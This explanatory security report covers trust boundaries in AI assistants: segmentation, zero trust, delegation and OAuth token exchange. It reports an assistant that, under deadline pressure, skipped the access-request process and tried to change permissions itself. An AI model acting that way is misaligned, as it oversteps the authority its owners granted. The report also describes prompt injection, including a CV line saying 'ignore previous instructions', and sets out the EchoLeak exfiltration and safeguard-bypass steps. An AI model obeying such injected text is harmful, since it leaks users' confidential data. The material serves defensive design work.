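# Trust boundaries in AI systems beyond the network: identity, data sensitivity and privilege

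## What a trust boundary is

A trust boundary is a place in a computer system where the amount of trust one part may give another changes, so the system needs a control there. A pharmacy counter is a similar boundary. Anyone can walk up to it and ask for drugs that can kill, so the pharmacist checks that there is a prescription and who signed it, which isn't necessary when another pharmacist makes the request. Engineers mark trust boundaries on design diagrams, usually with a dotted line, and then ask what could go wrong at each one.

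The most familiar trust boundaries follow the network, such as the firewall between the internet and a company's own machines. An AI assistant that reads mail and acts on it has other boundaries that no firewall marks. Describing them requires five more terms, all of which were in use long before such assistants existed.

A *principal* is a person, program or agent to which we can attribute actions and give permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls it "the unit of accountability". The doctor who signs a prescription is a principal, and so is the pharmacist who fills it. Several people can also share a principal, as when everyone on a shift uses the same till code. The till's log then shows that money went missing under that code, but not who took it.

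*Authentication* establishes who is asking, and *authorization* decides whether they may have what they ask for. A pharmacist can use an identity card to confirm that a customer is Ms Okafor, but needs a prescription to decide whether she gets morphine. *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues), an account of how Microsoft reviews its designs, makes the same distinction. Other sources use "authorization" more loosely. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of it, including a senior official's decision to let a whole system go into operation. At a trust boundary, authorization has the narrow sense of checking that a particular principal has approval for a particular action.

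NIST defines a *privilege* as a right that gives its holder access to an otherwise restricted object, state or resource. For example, the key to the controlled-drugs cabinet lets its holder open the cabinet, whatever their reason for doing so.

*Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023) defines *data classification* as putting lasting labels on data so that an organisation can handle each kind properly. In the pharmacy, the leaflets by the door are Public, the staff rota is Internal and a patient's record is Confidential. Many schemes grade only sensitivity, like the US government's three levels, which Microsoft uses as its example. The newer NIST draft, *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026), also allows classes by type of data or by business function. It shows how to find and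 label files but doesn't cover how to protect them. A label can't block access by itself, so another component has to read it and refuse the request.

### One dotted line, four readings

The dotted line that marks a trust boundary comes from threat modelling, the methodical review of a design for security problems. Reviewers start with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes and data stores, the outside parties it deals with, and the data flows between them. They then add the trust boundaries. Hernan and colleagues call these boundaries "perhaps the most subjective of all" the symbols, because trust depends on its purpose. People trust a dentist to treat their teeth, for example, but not to repair their car. A line between "trusted" and "untrusted" is therefore incomplete until reviewers specify what the trust is for.

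*Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) found three meanings for the symbol. It can mark different levels of trust or privilege. It can record an assumption about the attacker, such as that an outsider cannot reach a certain part of the system. It can also show deployment, such as which resources run on the same local network.

Their example is a hospital system that synchronises patient data with a cloud service. Two large boxes on the diagram, one around the hospital and one around the cloud service, show where things run. A smaller box around the cloud storage shows a change of privilege. The large cloud box can also mean that the attacker is outside it, which may not be true of the hospital box. The notation does not distinguish between these meanings, and Sion and colleagues warn that designers who use the boxes as a guide may therefore put their access checks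 in the wrong places.

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the Microsoft article, proposed a fourth reading in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*: a trust boundary indicates that some control separates principals, and that control creates the boundary. He considers all four readings aspects of the same thing. He also gives an example in which the answer depends on perspective. Several clients that distrust each other use one server. The server probably has reason to keep their data apart too, but once a client's data reaches the server, the client can only trust the server to keep it separate, or encrypt it.

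The history of the term does not favour the network reading, since the privilege reading is more than twenty years old. In *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack went through the early textbooks on his shelf. The first edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* (2002) did not mention trust boundaries, but the second edition defined them a year later. Swiderski and Snyder's *Threat Modeling* (2004) used the term "privilege boundaries" for boundaries between parts of a system that have different trust levels, or whose actions require different ones.

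Microsoft uses "security boundary" for a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorizes it. In practice, according to a comment Shostack quotes, the company reserves the term for trust boundaries it has defended well over a long time. Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it.

That objection seems right, and it also counts slightly against his own fourth reading. If the control creates the boundary, a system without controls has no boundaries for a reviewer to find. It is more useful to define a trust boundary as a change of trust that some control must enforce, and this report uses the term that way from here on. The boundary then exists even if nobody has built the control, so a review can record the missing control as a defect. Deployment is one of several clues to where trust changes.

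This reading does not remove the subjectivity that Hernan and colleagues complained of, since two reviewers can still disagree about where trust changes. Hernan and colleagues describe a theorist who would skip any flow that lies wholly inside a trust boundary, and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathize with both, and would give the exposed flows more effort without ignoring the others. If someone has drawn the boundary in the wrong place, the theorist's rule skips the flows that most need review.

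### The parts of an AI assistant

An assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, so a surrounding program assembles the text, passes it to the model, reads the output and acts on it.

The *context* is all the text the model gets for one step. It typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any text the surrounding program has fetched, in one continuous sequence.

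Much of the fetched text comes from document retrieval. In the usual design, which *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) describes, a retriever turns the user's query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages in an index whose numbers are closest, and adds those passages to the context. This search selects passages by relevance and does not check permissions. Dehghantanha notes that retrieval can return documents the user has no right to see unless the designers add an access check.

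The assistant acts through *tool calls*. The model writes a structured request, such as the name of a mail tool with a recipient and a message, and the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the context. The cycle of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the context repeats until the assistant has met the goal, used up its budget or refused. A tool call is only text until the surrounding program executes it with its own privileges, so Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs.

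### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text, placed in data, that a language model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the tool because the recruiter will feed the CV in.

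Databases had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text arrives, so the database can only treat that text as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix doesn't carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. David C writes that inside a language model there is only ever the "next token". He considers the comparison with SQL dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equivalent fix, whereas *Adaptive Evaluation* classes prompt injection as the newest case of the same old failure. The disagreement matters less than it seems because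 both rely mainly on safeguards outside the model.

Developers try to help the model by wrapping each part of the context in tags that mark it as system instructions, user text or tool output, and by training the model to rank these sources. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

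Older measurements are consistent with this. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art and found no dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data in any of them. Neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning produced one that was both reliable and useful. Those models are long out of date, so the result is mostly of historical interest. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented where instructions and data share one representational space and the architecture does not enforce a separation. Even if the proof holds, it does not rule out perfect prevention in other architectures, and attacks that remain possible can still be very rare.

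The better models seem to be approaching the point where prompt injection rarely succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, among its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most in prompt injection robustness.

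This is real progress, but such rates depend heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. More training on attacks doesn't always help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a case in which it left agents easier to hijack, and a bigger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. An assistant that accepts mail from strangers lets the attacker choose how often to try, so even a low success rate per attempt is a poor reason to give it access to payroll.

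Even with a perfectly obedient model, a system would still have to decide which outside requests to follow. Assistants are useful partly because they act on requests they come across. A customer's email asking for the current price list is outside data, but it is also an instruction that the company would want followed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, makes the general point that once a system has separated instructions from data, it still needs a deterministic way to decide when following a new instruction is safe.

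The paper treats the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, as an untrusted component whose requests something else must check. It puts the model outside the trusted computing base, the set of parts whose correct operation security depends on. Dehghantanha counts the model's weights inside that set, since tampering with them would undermine the system. On either account, the model's output needs a check before it has any effect. This is true even without an attacker, because a model that misreads an honest request can produce the same harmful tool call as one that has processed a malicious email.

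### A sales assistant in one network zone

Suppose a company gives its salespeople an AI assistant. It reads their mail, searches an index of 1,000 documents, reads and changes customer records, and sends mail. Fifty of the documents are human resources pay files, which salespeople are not allowed to read. All the assistant's servers share one network zone, a set of machines that the network rules treat alike. The assistant runs under one service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, and this account can read everything, including the pay files.

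A salesperson asks an AI assistant what bonus the company agreed for the northern region. The retriever may well find the closest passages in a pay file. The salesperson isn't allowed to read that file, but the request reaches the index under the assistant's service account, which is allowed to. The passage goes into the context, and the salesperson gets the answer without anyone having attacked the system.

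Suppose the inbox also holds an email in which a stranger asks the assistant to send its latest figures to an outside address. The salesperson asks for a summary of the day's mail. If the model treats the stranger's request as an instruction, it can search for the figures and write a call to the mail tool, and the surrounding program will send the message. The log will list the service account as the sender. On a diagram with trust boundaries drawn by deployment, the search, the pay file, the stranger's request and the tool call are all in the same box.

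## What network segmentation controls and what it cannot see

Network segmentation divides a company's machines into zones and puts firewalls between them. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) describes a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with different security needs, which is still its basic function.

The sales assistant's servers all share one zone, so there may be no firewall decision to examine. Scarfone and Hoffman point out that traffic between internal machines often doesn't pass through a network firewall. To test segmentation fairly, suppose the company now puts a firewall between the assistant and the document index.

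### How a firewall decides

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header with addresses on it, like the outside of an envelope. The simplest kind of firewall, a packet filter, uses the header and ignores the contents. Its inputs are:

- the source address, which identifies the sending machine
- the destination address
- the protocol, such as TCP, which carries most web and mail traffic
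- the port numbers, of which the destination port generally identifies the service that should receive the packet
- the network interface the packet is passing through, and whether it is going in or out.

The filter compares these fields with a list of rules. Many firewalls work down the list until a rule matches, then allow or block the packet as that rule specifies. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend blocking whatever the company's policy doesn't expressly permit, so the last rule normally blocks everything else.

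Suppose the assistant's server has the address 10.20.0.5 and the index has 10.20.1.9. The company writes one rule, which allows TCP traffic from 10.20.0.5 to 10.20.1.9 on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. A packet from the assistant to that port passes. If the assistant tries port 22, which administrators use for remote logins, the packet matches only the last rule and the firewall drops it. The firewall also drops a packet from a salesperson's laptop to the index, because the source address doesn't match the company's rule.

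Most firewalls now add *stateful inspection*, keeping a table of open connections. When the assistant opens a connection to the index, the firewall checks its rules and adds a line to the table. After the two machines complete their opening exchange, the firewall lets through all later traffic that matches that line. It blocks a packet forged to look like part of an open connection if the table lists no such connection. The assistant can also send a hundred searches over one connection after a single check against the rules.

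### Two searches, one verdict

The assistant makes two searches for the same salesperson. One is for the current price list, and the other is the search about the northern region's bonus, which turns up a pay file.

| | Search that finds the price list | Search that finds the pay file |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | 10.20.0.5 | 10.20.0.5 |
| Destination address | 10.20.1.9 | 10.20.1.9 |
| Protocol and destination port | TCP, 443 | TCP, 443 |
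| **Firewall's verdict** | **Allow** | **Allow** |
| May the salesperson read the document? | Yes | No |

Better rules would not help, because a packet filter decides using only the header fields and the connection table. If these are the same for two requests, any set of rules will treat the requests the same way. The source port may differ between the two searches, since the sending machine usually picks a new one for each connection, but the port has nothing to do with pay files, so no sensible rule could depend on it.

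Network segmentation also cannot distinguish between people who use the same assistant. Requests made for a human resources manager and a salesperson both reach the index from 10.20.0.5. Nor can it distinguish a request to read a customer record from a request to delete it when both go to the same port on the same database.

Scarfone and Hoffman describe application firewalls that also inspect the contents of traffic, so they can block emails with a forbidden type of attachment, or allow downloads from a server but block uploads. Some proxies, which relay traffic between two machines, can also require each user to log in. A firewall like this might well be able to distinguish a request to read data from a request to delete it.

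The firewall would still struggle with the two searches, because it would receive only the service account's login both times. It could block replies from the index that contain words like "salary", but then the human resources manager couldn't use the assistant for her own work. The connection is also encrypted, so the firewall would have to decrypt it before scanning anything.

The company could also move the fifty pay files to an index on a separate server. The files would then have their own network address, and the company could block the assistant from reaching it. Many companies already put firewalls around their accounting and personnel networks. Provided nobody had left copies elsewhere, blocking the assistant this way would have prevented the leak, however the salesperson phrased the question.

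But human resources staff also lose the assistant for pay questions, because the firewall cannot distinguish their requests from anyone else's. Board papers and draft contracts would each need their own server, and someone would have to file every new document on the right one. This is probably worth the trouble for a few very sensitive collections, but it is a poor way to manage permissions for a whole company.

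### What segmentation does well

Suppose someone breaks into the assistant's server through an ordinary software bug. In an unsegmented network, the intruder can then try to reach every other machine in the company, a step security engineers call *lateral movement*. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) distinguishes coarse firewall rules at the network's edge from microsegmentation, which uses finer rules that also govern traffic between internal services. With microsegmentation, the intruder can reach one port on the index and the few other services the assistant needs, but not the payroll database. The intruder can still search all 1,000 documents, because the assistant is able to search them.

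Segmentation also limits outgoing connections. The assistant's server has no reason to contact arbitrary websites, so the firewall can block every destination except those on a list. If a stranger's email leads the model to write a tool call that uploads the sales figures to the stranger's website, the surrounding program tries to connect and the firewall blocks it. This protection doesn't depend on the model, and no wording in an email changes a firewall rule. That is a considerable advantage because the success rate of prompt injection varies so much with the setting.

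But the assistant has to send mail. It passes each message to the company's mail server, a permitted destination, which delivers it to whatever address the message specifies. The firewall between the assistant and the mail server cannot distinguish a quotation for a customer from a set of figures for the stranger, so a permitted destination that will forward data to anyone is almost as useful to a thief as an open route.

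### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the researchers' disclosure.

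The attacker needed no account and could not query Copilot. They only had to send an employee an email that read like normal business correspondence but contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, the retriever fetched the email along with internal files, putting the attacker's text and the company's confidential material in the same context.

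The model followed the stranger's instructions and included an image in its answer, with confidential data written into the image's web address. A browser must request an image from its address to display it, so the data went out with that request, without a click.

Microsoft had defenses against several of these steps. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, and a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but the attack got past both. The last safeguard was a Content-Security-Policy, an allow list of domains from which a web page may load material, enforced by the browser rather than a firewall. The list didn't include the attacker's domain, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch another web address if a request contained one. The browser therefore contacted Teams, as the policy permitted, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

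EchoLeak is good evidence about network firewalls, although it doesn't show one failing, because an outbound rule based on destinations has the same weakness as the browser's list. A company that uses Teams has to allow traffic to Teams, so its firewall would very likely have let the request through.

A stricter allow list would have closed this route, and Reddy and Gujral recommend one. A service that forwards requests to arbitrary addresses shouldn't be on any such list. But a list of domain names doesn't show what each service will do on request, and large companies depend on many services.

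The data got out through two trust-boundary crossings unrelated to network zones. Outside text entered a context that also held confidential files, and then the model's output became a request that the browser carried out. Excessive access rights don't explain the leak either. In Reddy and Gujral's account, Copilot could read the employee's mail and the files the employee could open, which is a better arrangement than the sales assistant's service account.

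Reddy and Gujral propose controls at both points. One of their suggestions, wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey it, is weak for the reasons given in Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion. Access rules based on a text's source are more promising. Microsoft's patches reportedly also added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These options make the assistant less useful, but they prevent the model from following instructions in the messages they exclude.

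Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a little strong, since only the researchers carried out the attack, as far as anyone has reported. But the design weakness was real, and exploiting it required no unusual access.

### Cutting off a compromised agent

Responders also use network controls after an incident, disconnecting the affected machine to stop the damage from spreading. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and later published its findings as Internal Report 8621. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, participants discussed how isolating a single host may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can have access to several tools and connected services. The report names credential revocation and containment based on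 an agent's permissions as areas that need more attention.

For example, suppose an attacker has taken control of the sales assistant and the company disconnects its server. The program on that server can no longer make tool calls. But if it has already set up a rule in the mail service that forwards new messages to an outsider, the mail service will keep forwarding them. If the attacker has copied the service account's password, they can use it from any other machine that can reach the customer records.

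Cancelling the password stops that second route from everywhere at once, but it also shuts the assistant down for every salesperson, since they all share the account. Responders still have to find and delete the forwarding rule. To do that, they need a record of what the account did and a list of what it could do, and a network map provides neither.

The workshop finding summarizes expert discussion rather than experimental results. Its boldest version is from one of the speakers, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, whose abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) calls for containment based on "authorization scope rather than network segments". Rejecting network segments as a basis for containment seems to go too far, because disconnecting a server is quick and works before anyone has established which passwords the agent holds.

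Other responses have drawbacks too. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, another speaker, mentioned the choice between stopping an agent halfway through a task and cutting off a document index that other systems still rely on. NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guide to cover such cases, but MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency has set no deadlines.

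### Zero trust and policy enforcement points

Long before AI assistants, security experts argued that a machine's location is a poor reason to trust it. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs founded in 2004, said that companies could no longer rely on a perimeter and should protect systems and data more directly. Google applied a similar idea in BeyondCorp, which it described publicly from 2014. Its staff could use internal applications from any network, and access depended on the user and the device.

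NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, Special Publication 800-207, set out the general approach in 2020. As Chandramouli and Butcher summarize it, *zero trust* means not implicitly trusting a user because of where they connect from, or a device because of who owns it. Designers protect individual resources instead of network segments and assume an attacker is already inside. Each access decision should consider the identities of the user, service and device, and grant only as much privilege as the request needs. The name is somewhat exaggerated, since the system does trust people, but only for a particular request and after a check.

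That check has two parts. A *policy decision point* decides whether the policy permits a request, and a *policy enforcement point* sits in the request's path and allows or blocks it accordingly. A firewall is also an enforcement point, but it uses very few inputs.

Chandramouli and Butcher require that requests cannot bypass the components that enforce policy, that someone can verify these components work, and that they are independent of the application's code. These requirements are a useful test for an AI assistant. If developers add "never reveal pay data to salespeople" to the assistant's standing instructions, the model may not follow that instruction, nobody can verify its effect on every possible question, and it operates inside the component it should restrain. A program in front of the index that checks each document before releasing it can meet all three requirements.

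*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), published jointly by the German and French cybersecurity agencies, the BSI and ANSSI, recommends giving LLM-based systems only the access rights they need, making their decision-making transparent and having humans supervise critical decisions.

For the sales assistant, all three recommendations would require controls other than firewall settings. The first would mean removing the service account's access to the pay files. The second, transparency, could mean a log that shows which documents and tool calls led to each outgoing message. Under the third, a salesperson might have to approve any mail to a new outside address.

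Limiting access is probably the most dependable of these measures, because it works even when nobody is paying attention. A log mostly helps after the event, and a salesperson who has approved fifty harmless emails today may not read the next one carefully. The company also has to work out which decisions are critical. Sending email to a stranger should count, and changing a customer's bank details might too, even though it involves no outside address.

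### Segmentation by workload identity

Segmentation rules based on network addresses are arguably old-fashioned. Many companies now segment by *workload identity* instead. A workload is a running program, and its identity is a cryptographic credential. Chandramouli and Butcher explain how to do this for applications made up of many small services.

Each service gets a short-lived certificate. A small program called a *sidecar proxy* runs beside each service, intercepts everything the service sends or receives, and acts as a policy enforcement point. When one service calls another, the two sides verify each other's certificates and set up an encrypted connection. The proxy then checks whether the policy allows the call.

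The certificate check happens once per connection because repeating it for every request would slow the application down. To limit the risk, companies keep connections short, sometimes between 15 and 30 minutes.

In Chandramouli and Butcher's example, Service 1 may call Service 2 on port 443, but only with GET, the web's standard command for reading, and only on the path "/public". An older kind of rule would let one range of addresses call another on that port without restricting what the call does.

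Segmentation rules that name services improve on rules that list addresses because they stay valid when programs move between machines, as they often do in a cloud. Address rules have to be updated to match these moves. People can also spot a mistake more easily in "the order service may call the inventory service" than in a list of addresses.

The extra detail matters especially for AI assistants. If the customer database uses different commands for reading and deleting, the company can let the assistant read records and have the proxy refuse every deletion. Any deletion commands sent by a hijacked model would then fail.

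The proxy has better inputs than the packet filter had, but it still gives the same verdict on the search for the price list and the search for the pay file. In both, the caller is the assistant, the receiver is the index, and the command and path are the same because all searches use the same function. The company could give the pay files a separate path, which would be cheaper than a separate server, but this would again shut out human resources staff along with the salespeople.

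One common way of writing these rules could even make the problem harder to notice. Companies often don't know which of their services need to call each other, so Chandramouli and Butcher suggest observing the calls that services make today and then writing rules that allow only the legitimate ones. For the sales assistant, this method would record many calls to the index each day, and the resulting rule would permit those calls, including the searches that already return pay data.

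Chandramouli and Butcher treat the user's right to a particular resource as a separate requirement from service identity, one that needs a signed token carrying the user's identity from service to service. They don't cover rules about the content of a request. They also want companies to keep network rules, partly because regulations require them, though they would loosen some as identity rules take over. An assistant's outbound rules should be the last to be loosened, since they still work after the model has followed a stranger's instructions.

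With user tokens in place, the index can withhold the pay file from a salesperson and release it to a human resources manager, which fixes the first of the sales assistant's two leaks. The second leak, caused by the stranger's email, remains. Chandramouli and Butcher base their requirement for user authentication on the premise that "all application requests are triggered by user actions". That premise is reasonable for software in which a click leads to a predictable request, but not for an assistant that reads mail. When the stranger's email leads the model to search for the latest sales figures, the search still carries the salesperson's token. Since the salesperson may read those figures, the index releases them without breaking any rule about services or users.

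## Identity boundaries: on whose authority a request is made

A salesperson is allowed to read 950 of the 1,000 documents in the sales assistant's index; the other 50 are pay files. But the index checks the assistant's service account's permissions instead of hers, so her *effective permission*, meaning everything she can do through the accounts and credentials within her reach, covers all 1,000. She gained access to the pay files when the company switched the assistant on, though neither the network nor her own permissions changed.

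An identity boundary is a trust boundary where a request starts to run under a different identity. For example, a salesperson's question reaches an AI assistant under her name, and the assistant then passes it on under the name of a service account.

Limiting the service account to 950 documents has the same drawback as moving the pay files to a separate server, because human resources staff also lose access to those files. As long as users have different rights, any single set of permissions will be too broad for some of them or too narrow for others. Companies probably err towards too broad, because users complain when they can't find a document but usually not when they can see one they shouldn't. The index needs to check each request against the rights of the person who made it, so the request must include that person's identity.

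### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the same kind of failure in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can execute, and could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write to the system directory that held them.

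Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

The operating system's check worked as designed, but the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators and the customer, and no way to specify which of them it was relying on for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler, so the compiler can't write there on the customer's behalf.

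A *confused deputy* is a program that uses its privileges because someone without them led it to. The sales assistant is one whenever it fetches a pay file for a salesperson, even if she meant no harm and was only asking about bonuses.

A language model is easier to mislead than Hardy's compiler because anything in its context can influence what it does. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update column by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an enterprise assistant meant to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to change the permissions directly. This is one anecdote, but it shows that very little pressure can be enough to mislead a model. If the assistant had been running under a shared administrator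 account, the attempt would have succeeded.

### Four ways of acting for a person

The simplest arrangement is for the salesperson to give the assistant her own password. The index then applies her permissions and withholds the pay files, which improves on the service account. But the log attributes everything to her, including actions she never asked for. If a customer record disappears, nobody can tell from the log whether she deleted it or the assistant did. A thief who gets the password from the assistant can also use it anywhere else she does.

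NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. An agent that runs on someone's laptop under their user account has much the same effect, even if nobody gave it a password. Fisher and Galluzzo object mainly that this undermines the ability to prove later who carried out a transaction (*non-repudiation*), which banks and hospitals depend on.

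Under a shared service account, the index receives the assistant's login, applies the assistant's permissions and logs the service account. As Vuppala points out, when someone later asks why a person could see certain data, there is no record of who wanted it or who approved it. The assistant could keep its own log of who asked for what, and investigators could match the two logs by time, but that is laborious and relies on records from the program under suspicion. Anyone who steals the service account's password gets all 1,000 documents, the customer records and the mail.

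In *impersonation*, a central server issues the assistant a token, or digital pass, in the salesperson's name. The index can't distinguish this token from one she obtained herself, so it applies her permissions, and the log again lists only her. A stolen token is less damaging than a stolen password because it can expire within minutes and work at only one service. However, some systems let a trusted program obtain tokens for any user without proof that the user is present. Anyone who steals that program's credential can act as any user in the company.

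In *delegation*, the token lists both the salesperson and the assistant. The index applies her permissions, and the log records that the assistant acted for her. The receiving system can also have rules about the pair. For example, a customer database could let her delete a record herself but block the assistant from deleting it for her.

| | What the receiving system gets | Name in its log | Documents a salesperson can reach | What a thief gains |
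|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own password | Her login | Hers | 950 | All her rights, wherever the password works |
| Shared service account | The assistant's login | The service account's | 1,000 | Everything the assistant can do for anyone |
| Impersonation | A token in her name | Hers | 950 | Her rights at one service until the token expires |
| Delegation | A token with both identities | Both | 950 | The same, minus anything the assistant may not do |

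Usage varies, and NIST's post also uses "impersonates" for an agent that has only borrowed someone's login. Both cases look the same in the log, but a theft would do different damage in each, so it is worth finding out which is meant.

Delegation is the best of the four for nearly any company assistant. It takes more work to set up, and an older application may be able to log only one username, so the second identity gets lost at the last step. A service account is still reasonable for a job that no particular person requested, such as rebuilding the index every night.

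### Token exchange, step by step

Developers usually build delegation with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without having their password. An *authorization server* issues tokens, and the services that hold the data accept them. A token is often a short list of fields with the server's digital signature, so the receiving service can detect any alteration.

RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020, defines *token exchange*, in which a program submits one token and receives another suited to its next call. Suppose the salesperson signed in at nine o'clock and now asks the assistant about the northern region's bonus.

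1. The assistant already has the token from her sign-in. It identifies her, and it is only for use with the assistant.
2. The assistant sends this token to the authorization server as the *subject token*, which identifies the person it is acting for. It adds an *actor token*, which identifies the assistant itself. It also specifies that it wants to call the document index, and that it wants to read.
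3. The authorization server verifies both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for this person at this service. The standard leaves that policy to the company. Her token can include a field that lists who may act for her, which the server can take into account.
4. The server issues a new token, and the assistant sends it to the index with the search.

The old and new tokens might look like this:

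| Field | Token from her sign-in | Token for the index |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (for whom) | The salesperson | The salesperson |
| Actor (by whom) | None | The sales assistant |
| Audience (where it is valid) | The sales assistant | The document index |
| Scope (for what) | Use the assistant | Read documents |
| Expiry | 17:00 | Five minutes after issue |

If the assistant leaves out the actor token, the server may issue a token without an actor field, which results in impersonation. Because the same standard allows both arrangements, a reviewer who hears that a system "uses token exchange" still has to ask which one it produces.

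The index has several checks to make before it returns anything:

- The signature is valid and comes from an authorization server the index trusts.
- The token hasn't expired.
- The audience is the index itself.
- The scope covers reading.
- This actor may make this kind of request for this subject.
- The subject may read each document that the search has found.

The last check reduces the 1,000 documents to 950. The token isn't enough for this check because its scope permits reading but doesn't specify which documents. An index that makes the other five checks and then searches with its own full rights will still release the pay file, even though every token involved is valid. The index has to check the salesperson's permissions for each document before any passage enters the model's context.

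The same goes for testing. Vuppala notes that a test with a service account proves only that the service account can see something. To test the sales assistant, someone should sign in as a salesperson and ask about pay.

Scopes are often coarse, but a related standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request narrower permission, such as to view a single dashboard. Neither standard determines what an employee may delegate. A company could decide that its salespeople may have the assistant read customer records for them but not change bank details, and the receiving system would have to enforce that rule.

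If the index needs to call another service, it can exchange the token it received for a new one that lists the index as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. Under RFC 8693, the receiver bases its decision only on the subject and the current actor. The earlier actors are recorded only for information, which helps an investigator but does not narrow permissions along the chain.

### Why a token should not travel further

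The assistant could more simply pass the salesperson's sign-in token straight to the index. The token is genuine and identifies the right person, so an index that ignored the audience field would accept it.

Suppose the company also has a lunch-ordering tool, and employees sign in to it through the same authorization server. If the customer database ignores the audience field, anyone who breaks into the lunch tool can collect the tokens of employees who use it and read customer records with them. If the database checks the field, it rejects those tokens because they were issued for the lunch tool.

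Passing tokens on also makes the log incomplete. The salesperson's sign-in token doesn't list the assistant as an actor, so if the assistant forwards it, the index can't record that the assistant made the call. The assistant ends up impersonating the salesperson instead of acting as a delegate, even though nobody chose that arrangement.

The rule matters a great deal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data. An agent may use a dozen MCP servers, each written by a different person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCP relies mainly on OAuth to authorize agents' access.

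MCP's November 2025 specification limits each token to one server. When a client requests a token, it must specify which server the token is for. The server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. If the server calls another service, it must obtain a separate token for that call and must not forward the one it received.

Getting a separate token for the further service is inconvenient, particularly when that service belongs to another company with its own authorization server. That server has no basis for accepting a token issued by an unrelated server, so the user may have to sign in and consent again. NIST's post lists newer standards that aim to make this easier, but developers will probably be tempted to forward the token they already have for as long as that works.

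### Stolen tokens

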